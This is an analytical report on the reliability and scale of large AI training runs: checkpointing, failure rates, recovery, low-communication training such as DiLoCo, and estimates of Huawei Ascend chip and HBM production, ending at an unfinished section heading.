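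Matching a Blackwell cluster's peak compute takes 3.2 times as many Ascend 910Cs, so each 910C would have to run 3.2 times as long between failures for the two clusters to fail equally often. There is little reason to expect this, since both chips have two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Memory errors may rise more slowly than the number of chips, because each 910C has less memory than a Blackwell. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s with 40. If errors rise in proportion to capacity, the 910C cluster would have a little over twice as many as the Blackwell cluster.

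### The best interval between checkpoints

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. Let s be the time that training pauses for each save, T the interval between saves, F the mean time between failures, and R the time it takes to notice a failure and restart. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2F) + R/F

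The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T, −s/T² + 1/(2F), is zero. This gives

T = √(2sF)

smallest share lost ≈ √(2s/F) + R/F

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to a 1974 paper by Young. If failures come every hour, the best interval between saves is 1.4 minutes when each save pauses training for one second, and 7.7 minutes when the pause lasts 30 seconds.

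With 3.2 times as many chips, the time lost to saving and repeating work rises by a factor of 1.8, the square root of 3.2, but the time lost to restarts rises by a factor of 3.2. Fast restarts therefore matter more in a cluster of weaker chips.

As an example, 10,000 Blackwells and 32,000 Ascend 910Cs both have a BF16 peak of 25 exaFLOP/s. Suppose that every chip causes a failure once in 50,000 hours and that each save takes 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1. The Blackwell cluster then fails every 5 hours and should save every 5 minutes. The Ascend cluster fails every 1.6 hours and should save every 2.8 minutes. The table uses Saxena and colleagues' formula:

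availability = (1 − s/T) ÷ (1 + (T/2 + R)/F)

| Time to notice a failure and restart | Availability, 10,000 stronger chips | Availability, 32,000 weaker chips | Compute the weaker cluster loses by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 minutes | 85% | 64% | 24% |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 88% | 8% |
| 2.5 minutes | 98% | 95% | 3% |

The first and last rows use times from *FlashRecovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested PyTorch's default settings and the paper's own recovery system on about 5,000 Ascend chips.

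Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, since even Meta's method of saving checkpoints would work on clusters of up to about 70 million GPUs. But this calculation leaves out the time spent restarting after failures. Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading a checkpoint for Llama 3.1 takes five minutes. With 600,000 chips, the cluster would fail after every five minutes of training, so it would spend half its time restarting. Very large clusters would have to recover in seconds.

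### Measured interruptions

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s still has the most detailed public record of interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 came every 3.1 hours on average, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption took away at most about 17 minutes of training.

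Meta lost much more of its training time to failures on an earlier model, OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues cite about 110 failures in two months on 992 GPUs, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a figure of 56% for the share of training time spent dealing with failures. These figures imply more than seven hours per failure. At 17 minutes each, the same failures would have taken up about 2% of the time.

The table compares published failure rates. The 1,024-GPU figure comes from *TrainMover* (2024). Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026) quotes the projection for 131,072 GPUs, which Meta's researchers based on data from their own clusters.

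| Run or cluster | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, GPU failures only | 384 | 3.5–7 days | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 13 hours | 13,000 |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3.1 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta's projection | 131,072 | 0.23 hours | 30,000 |

The rates per chip differ by a factor of up to eight, so 50,000 hours is a fairly optimistic assumption for a new cluster.

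More recent reports give productive time instead of failure rates. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. No failure rate for a large Ascend cluster appears to be public. Zhang and colleagues classified the failures on a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascend chips but don't say how many occurred.

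Their breakdown suggests that the network is a weak point. Network problems caused 57% of the hardware failures, or about a third of all failures, whereas Meta attributed only 8% of its unexpected interruptions to switches and cables. The categories may not match exactly.

### Optical links

Optical links add many parts that can fail. CloudMatrix 384 has 18 optical modules per chip, so 32,000 chips would need about 576,000 of them. If each lasted five years on average, one would fail about every five minutes.

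Optical links can also drop out briefly without breaking. In slides for the 2025 Hot Chips conference, Huawei (2025) reports 3.9 of these "flickers" a day in a supernode of 512 chips. A flicker longer than 100 milliseconds can cause a chip failure if the chips are directly reading or writing one another's memory. That is one flicker per 3,150 chip-hours, 16 times the per-chip rate of Meta's interruptions. Many flickers may be too short to do harm, but a large Ascend cluster would lose too much computing time if it restarted after each one.

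Huawei handles failures by providing spare paths and racks. If data are lost, the hardware resends them over another link in the same module. Connections run to more than one module, so if a module fails, another can take over. Spare racks can also replace failed ones. Huawei claims that these measures make the time between failures 100 times longer, but ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips* describes this as a target. The slide with this claim also shows an increase from one hour to one month, which would be about 700 times longer, and no published measurements appear to support either figure. In slides for a SIGCOMM networking conference, Huawei acknowledges that larger networks with more layers are less reliable.

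### Slow chips and silent errors

Some faults slow a run down without stopping it, and one slow chip or link can delay thousands of other chips. Meta's engineers found slow chips hard to identify because their effects often looked like slow communication. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which competing programs and network problems slowed training by 35% on average. These slowdowns reduce utilisation in the formula for effective compute, so a utilisation figure measured over a whole run already includes them.

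Silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, are harder to find. The next all-reduce spreads the wrong result to every copy of the model. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to such errors. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent errors, and in one case finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress tests.

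The latest checkpoint may already contain the error, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one. They find that if detection is slow, the best checkpoint interval is slightly longer than the time it takes to detect an error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that the square-root rule still holds approximately.

### Faster recovery

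With PyTorch's default settings, chips waiting for a failed one take 30 minutes to report an error. The developer then has to restart every process and reconnect the chips. On Ascend clusters, Zhang and colleagues found that restarting took 231 seconds with 1,824 chips and 1,115 seconds with 5,472. GPU clusters are also slow to restart. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds.

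Zhang and colleagues, who include Huawei engineers, shortened each stage of recovery. Monitoring programs on every server detect most failures within about ten seconds. Only the failed server has to be set up from scratch, and it gets its weights from another copy of the model instead of a checkpoint, so the run repeats at most one step. Recovery took 147.5 seconds on 4,800 chips, only about 50% longer than on 32. The team caused these failures on purpose, though, and the monitoring may be slow to detect a process that stalls without crashing.

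ByteDance keeps spare servers running so they can take over immediately. Four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 servers in about 99% of cases. When the software can't tell which server is faulty, it removes a whole group, such as eight servers, although usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance also saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

Spare servers tie up a small share of a cluster's chips. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster would need 480 spare servers, about 0.4% of the total, if each replacement took a day. A larger cluster of weaker chips would need more spares, but about the same share.

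Many failures don't require new hardware. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. For these cases, Kim and colleagues keep the model's state in memory outside the training process and have a second process ready to take over. On clusters of up to 72 A100s, this method recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems. One of those systems took 88 seconds to recover. On 131,072 GPUs at Meta's projected failure rate, recoveries of that length would still take up about 10.6% of the time.

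### CANN and CUDA

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. A model is built from operators, such as matrix multiplication and normalization, and each one needs a program written for the chip. If CANN lacks a fast version of an operator, engineers have to write one or combine several slower ones.

Users have published few measurements of how much computing time they lose to failures and immature software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, Chinese companies consider Huawei's software immature and still prefer NVIDIA's chips, even though those chips are hard to get. DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware adds that using more chips makes the software harder to write, because developers have to divide the work and handle failures across many more chips.

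Software caused 40% of the failures on Zhang and colleagues' Ascend cluster. About a third of those were segmentation faults, crashes in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. Meta blamed software bugs for 13% of its interruptions. The real difference is probably smaller, because Meta's figure covers a single, closely watched run.

Some of the loss from immature software is a one-off. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilisation by improving the software for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and later runs of the same model can reuse that work. If a developer needed 100 engineers for six months, at $200,000 a year each, their salaries would come to $10 million, which is little compared with the $3 billion cluster in the earlier electricity example. The delay could cost far more. If the cluster lasted five years and sat idle for those six months, the developer would lose a tenth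 of its value, or $300 million.

Developers have to adapt their software again whenever the model or the chip changes. DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention needed new programs, and the Ascend 950 has a new instruction set, so some of the code tuned for the 910C will probably need rewriting. Developers who use NVIDIA's chips also keep changing their code. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data, and these restarts made up 17% of all recorded incidents.

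Inefficiency that remains after tuning raises the peak compute needed for every run. If an Ascend cluster levels off at 30% utilisation and an NVIDIA cluster at 40%, a developer using Ascend needs a third more peak compute for the same run. Estimates should count this loss under utilisation and include only time lost to crashes and restarts under availability.

### A range for availability

A reasonable estimate is that a run on 10,000 to 50,000 weaker chips keeps 80% to 95% of its computing time, with 90% as the central estimate. Reaching 95% requires recovering from failures about as fast as in Zhang and colleagues' test. A 50,000-chip cluster that takes ten minutes to recover would keep 83% if its chips failed as often as Meta's, and less if they failed more often.

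Meta's and ByteDance's results suggest that a training run on an NVIDIA cluster with the same peak compute would make progress 90% to 97% of the time, with 95% as the central estimate. The cluster of weaker chips would therefore lose about 5% of its effective compute to the extra failures. Huawei's claim of 99.8% for its Ascend 960 supernode seems to describe the hardware, not the share of time in which a training run makes progress.

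Availability would be lower on several hundred thousand chips. With 500,000 chips, a failure would occur every six minutes, and availability would be about 64% if recovery took 2.5 minutes or 82% if it took 30 seconds. No developer appears to have published results for a run of that size, so 60% to 85% is a more cautious estimate.

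## Can training run over slow links or between distant sites?

Chips need fast links when they split the layers of one copy of a model. Separate groups of chips, each with its own copy, can train over links at least a hundred times slower if they exchange results every few dozen or few hundred steps instead of at every step. In tests with two to four groups, this has reduced quality little or not at all, but the models had only about ten billion parameters.

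### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary data parallelism adds up the gradients from all chips at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that does this far less often. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and each round has four stages:

1. Every group of chips starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each group trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Inside the group, the chips can use any of the usual kinds of parallelism.
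3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, and an all-reduce averages these differences over all groups.
4. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. Every group loads the result and begins the next round.

The update rule is

Δ = average over groups of (old shared weights − group's new weights)

v = β × (old v) + Δ

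new shared weights = old shared weights − α × (Δ + β × v)

Here α is the outer learning rate, and v is the momentum, a running total of earlier changes that is multiplied by β each round. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule averages the groups' weights. Douillard and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. This form of momentum, called Nesterov momentum, is still the usual choice, according to *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026).

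Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H steps. Suppose two distant sites each have the 4,000-chip cluster from the earlier example and train the same 100-billion-parameter model, at 3.75 seconds per step. If they exchange BF16 gradients at every step, each site sends 200 gigabytes every 3.75 seconds, or 427 gigabits per second. With H = 100, the average falls to 4.3 gigabits per second.

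The link must be faster than the average data rate because the traffic comes in bursts. If training stops during each exchange and these pauses can take up no more than 5% of the time, the sites have about 20 seconds to send the 200 gigabytes, which requires 81 gigabits per second.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this burst in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. The groups exchange a few layers at a time, on a staggered schedule, and keep training while the data travel. When the update for those layers arrives, each group blends it with the changes it has made in the meantime. The groups also send their changes as 4-bit numbers. In simulations of models with one to 100 billion parameters, the chips could spend 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism.

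### What happens to the model's quality

Douillard and colleagues first tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged results every 500 steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with ordinary data parallelism using the same compute and number of steps.

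However, the ordinary run was a weak baseline because its batch was eight times the normal size. With the normal batch and eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 14.72 for the same compute, though it took eight times as long. Adding groups beyond eight also helped little, as going from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

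Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more carefully in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each method on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for two larger models. The groups exchanged results every 30 steps. The table shows the loss (a measure of prediction error) with ordinary training and the percentage change with DiLoCo, calculated from the published losses.

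| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

A single group has no other group to exchange results with, so its gain comes entirely from the outer optimizer. DiLoCo with two groups can therefore beat ordinary training even if splitting the run does some harm. The harm from splitting is the difference from the one-group column, which at ten billion parameters is zero for two groups and about 0.5% for four.

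Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. In Charles and colleagues' fit for ordinary training, loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.048. A 0.3% higher loss is equivalent to about 6% of the training compute, and the 1.1% increase for eight groups at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to about 25%. The increase in loss shrank as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four groups it then stayed at 0.3%. The reason could be the model size or the untuned settings of the two largest runs.

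DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than ordinary training, and the best batch size grew with the number of groups. This helps a developer with many weak chips, because batch size limits how many chips a run can use efficiently.

Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast the links between groups must be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. They used the original form of DiLoCo, which sends everything in one burst.

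| Steps between exchanges | Llama 3.1, 405B (Gbit/s) | DeepSeek-V3, 671B (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary data parallelism) | 324 | 687 |
| 10 | 184 | 391 |
| 50 | 60 | 127 |
| 100 | 34 | 72 |
| 300 | 13 | 28 |

Exchanging results 100 times less often reduces the required link speed only about tenfold, because the chips sit idle during each exchange. Longer gaps between exchanges also raise the loss, though less for larger models.

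### A few large data centres

A company that owns several large sites may not need DiLoCo. In the simulation, ordinary data parallelism for DeepSeek-V3 requires 687 gigabits per second between groups, which is less than one 800-gigabit optical link can carry. Larger models and faster clusters require more bandwidth, but a company can lease or lay many fibres between two sites.

Distance adds little delay to data parallelism. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, while Charles and colleagues assume that a training step of DeepSeek-V3 takes 20 seconds. But tensor parallelism needs exchanges in every layer, so the same delay would leave the chips waiting most of the time. Each site therefore has to hold at least one full copy of the model, which is easy for a data centre with thousands of chips.

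The main reason to spread a training run across sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes how hard it is to supply five gigawatts in one place in the United States. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Consistent with this prediction, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models.

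Developers have published little about how they divide their largest runs between sites. The clearest case is Google, whose 2023 technical report on Gemini described training the largest version on groups of TPUs in several data centres, with ordinary data parallelism between the groups. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google has since introduced Virgo, a network for workloads that outgrow one data centre, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for links between data centres.

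Splitting a run between sites helps a developer with less efficient chips because no single site has to supply all the power. By the earlier estimate, a three-month run of 10^27 FLOP would need 550,000 Ascend 910Cs and about one gigawatt. Three 350-megawatt sites could share that run. With enough fibre between them, they would produce the same model as a single site. With DiLoCo, the run would probably need only a few percent more compute, if the results at ten billion parameters hold for much larger models.

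### Clusters that mix kinds of chip

A developer who buys whatever is available may end up with several kinds of chip. In ordinary training, faster chips wait for slower ones at every step unless the developer gives each kind a share of the batch that suits its speed. DiLoCo needs similar chips only within a group, because the groups exchange nothing but changes to the weights.

The original DiLoCo, though, requires every group to finish the same number of steps before the exchange. If one group is twice as fast as another and their batches are equal, the faster group is idle half the time. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026, lets the groups exchange updates without waiting for one another.

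Google DeepMind (2026) found in its experiments that mixtures of chip generations running at different speeds produced models as good as those from a single type of chip. The mixtures included the TPU v5p and the v6e, which has about twice the v5p's peak BF16 compute, according to ZDNet Korea's *구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다*. Both chips come from the same designer and run the same software. Mixing Ascend and NVIDIA chips would be harder because engineers would have to write and maintain two versions of the training program and check that both compute the same thing.

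The same system trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. ZDNet Korea reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronised training. If both used the same links, the comparison favours the new method, because ordinary data parallelism would spend about a minute per step just exchanging BF16 gradients at 5 gigabits per second. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method requires 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

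Groups that don't wait for one another also cope better with failures, since the others keep training when one stops. NeuronFeed gives a training efficiency of 88% in a simulation of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, versus 27% for standard methods. If real clusters behave this way, a developer with several hundred thousand weaker chips would gain more from this tolerance of failures than from cheaper links. But the standard methods in the simulation may recover more slowly than the best current systems.

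A group of chips can still have too little memory to train the model. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the weights, gradients and optimizer data at 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, or almost eight tebibytes for a model with 535 billion parameters. Holding that would take at least 67 Ascend 910Cs, not counting activations. DiLoCo adds eight bytes per parameter for the shared weights and the momentum. The streaming version can keep nearly all of this extra data in the servers' main memory, so it uses only about 2% more accelerator memory for a 100-billion-parameter model.

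### Many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by large companies across their own clusters from training by communities over the internet. Communities have much slower links and smaller groups. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

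Low-communication methods remove most of this obstacle. Exchanging 4-bit numbers every 500 steps, instead of 32-bit numbers at every step, would cut the 5,000 years to a little over one year. But each participant would need almost 11 terabytes of accelerator memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of about 1.5 billion parameters.

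Splitting the model between participants avoids the memory limit but means they must again communicate frequently. Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, divides models into pipeline stages and compresses the activations sent between them up to a hundredfold. It has trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way.

Most of the larger runs have used some form of DiLoCo. An early one, described in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), spanned three countries on two continents and kept the chips computing 90–95% of the time. It showed that the method works over real distances for models of about a billion parameters.

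INTELLECT-1 was ten times larger and trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging 8-bit numbers, so they were computing 84% of the time. The exchange time implies links of roughly 0.4 gigabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a centrally trained one from the same period with similar compute, so the method doesn't seem to have wasted much compute.

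Two later models are larger. Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and had 70 contributors, according to 0G Labs (2026), a competitor. If it was trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 was, the training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. 0G Labs claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over links of 1 gigabit per second. The number of parameters alone doesn't show how much training a model received. The company is now retraining its model in public and has promised to release the weights and benchmarks.

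All these runs are much smaller than frontier training runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The most powerful active network it found was doing 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could do.

The penalty for splitting a run also grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI estimates from Charles and colleagues' results that eight groups need 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality, and that 10,000 groups would need six times as much. Charles and colleagues' own formula for loss by model size and number of groups gives about 1.6 and nine times. Both figures for 10,000 groups are extrapolated from eight, so they are rough guides at best.

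Thousands of participants also make the all-reduce harder to organise. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests training in which each group exchanges results with only one or two randomly chosen others. It worked best with two, but the largest model tested had 551 million parameters.

### How far could internet training go?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training by volunteers. Epoch AI largely agrees but expects a shortage of hardware to be the obstacle, because participants would have to pool an enormous number of chips. It gauges what is possible from two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity.

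The table applies the milder of the two penalties for 10,000 groups to the optimistic case and the harsher one to the sceptical case.

| | Optimistic | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the network | as much as Bitcoin's | as much as Folding@home's |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Extra compute from splitting | 6 times | 9 times |
| Equivalent run in one place (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 |

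In the sceptical case, the model's effective training compute would be somewhat lower than DeepSeek-V3's in 2024. In the optimistic case, it would be within a factor of four of the largest runs of late 2026, at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but no network of that size exists yet.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could last another three to six years, but that internet runs are unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

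At 20-fold growth, a training run over the internet could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2028. If frontier runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, they would reach about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP by then. That is more than ten times as much, even before counting the penalty for splitting the internet run across sites.

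## How many weaker chips can be had, and how large a run would they support?

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2026 range from about 300,000 to 1.5 million chips. Even if all 1.5 million were used together for 100 days, they could complete only about one training run the size of today's largest. No developer will have more than a fraction of them. The biggest Ascend cluster that any developer reportedly plans would support a run one-seventeenth to one-sixth the size of today's largest.

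### Wafers and yield

SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips on silicon wafers, using 7-nanometre-class processes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 of these wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Capacity could grow faster. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, and that Huawei was building three factories of its own with more combined capacity than SMIC had at the time.

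The number of chips per wafer depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The table applies this density to the dies in Huawei's AI chips. The 70% is an assumption, so the comparison between the two chips is more reliable than the numbers.

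| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| Peak compute per wafer (BF16, dense) | 5.5 PFLOP/s | 12 PFLOP/s |

The 950 is slower than the 910C in BF16, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs. Huawei can also use some defective dies by switching off the faulty cores, which may be why it sells the 950DT with different numbers of working cores.

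At seven 910Cs per wafer, SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month would make about 5 million chips a year. Patel and colleagues reach a similar total for 2026, assuming that SMIC makes nothing else and that Huawei has all the memory it needs. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel argued that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even at a 20% yield.

In practice, SMIC uses most of this capacity for other chips, such as phone processors, which are smaller and make better business sense while yields are poor. But Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Huawei Ascend 950s in 2026, which at 25 chips per wafer would take only about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's capacity.

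### Why memory is the tighter limit

Tom's Hardware attributes Huawei's chip shortage to SMIC's slow expansion of its 7- and 6-nanometre-class production, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of HBM. Huawei's product mix supports the HBM explanation. The 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic die, but only the 950DT, the version meant for training, needs HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026 but only 320,000 of the 950DT, a gap that a wafer shortage would not explain.

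The 950PR probably uses memory closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones and laptops. It holds as much data as the 910C's HBM but delivers it at half the speed.

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If joining them fails, Huawei loses all ten parts. Epoch AI assumes this happens to one package in five.

### The stock of foreign parts

Huawei built most of its earlier Ascends from foreign parts. It obtained about 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in violation of US export controls. Patel and colleagues calculated that these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others had acquired by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

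Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before US restrictions took full effect at the end of 2024. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

These stocks are probably close to exhausted, but no outside group has confirmed it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Epoch AI estimates the remaining memory as follows:

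- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost to packaging failures.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to this because smuggled memory replaced part of the stock in 2025. It assumes Huawei will use up the rest of the stock in 2026, and it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

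Huawei will then depend mainly on two Chinese manufacturers, ChangXin Memory (CXMT) and the much smaller XMC. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT started about 5,000 wafers of HBM a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making very little. If CXMT's output rises steadily, Huawei should have about three times as much domestic HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 chips, even after other Chinese chip designers take a larger share.

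### Estimates for 2024 to 2027

Analysts disagree by a factor of two or more about how many chips Huawei makes. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The plan also called for up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models. Notebookcheck estimates that Huawei could make at most about a million 910Cs in 2026.

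| Year | Ascend chips | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | all models, mostly 910B | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 805,000 | all models, including 653,000 910Cs | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | all models | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | about 300,000 | 910C only | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs possible with Chinese HBM alone | Patel and colleagues |
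| 2026 | up to 800,000 | all models, at two dies per chip | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc |
| 2026 | about 1 million | 910C only, upper limit | Notebookcheck |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | all models | Epoch AI |
| 2027 | 240,000–720,000 | chips possible with Chinese HBM alone | calculated from Epoch AI's figures |

The two totals of about 800,000 for 2025 are probably not independent, since Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for much of its memory data. Patel and colleagues' count of 910Cs is more than twice what Bloomberg's report implies. They consider another reported figure, 200,000 Ascends, far too low.

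The lowest and highest estimates for 2026 are close on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI expects 240,000. Epoch AI reaches a total of 1.5 million by adding 430,000 910Cs from the old stock, 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory, and 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has since put the 950PR into mass production, so Epoch AI's total is more plausible for all chips. Its figure for chips well suited to training is 750,000.

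Huawei's revenue is a rough check on these counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT. The two figures fit only if the other models are much cheaper, Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud, or sales exceeded the forecast, which Huawei made early in the year.

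No analyst cited here gives a total for 2027. The table's range comes from tripling Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. That would be enough memory for about 720,000 chips if Huawei kept making the 950DT, which has 96 gigabytes. The 960DT, due early in 2027, needs 288 gigabytes, so the same memory would be enough for only 240,000. The 720,000 950DTs would have 1.5 times the total peak FP8 compute of the 240,000 960DTs. Either way, much of the growth would only replace the 910Cs that Huawei can no longer build from foreign stock.

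### Compared with NVIDIA's output

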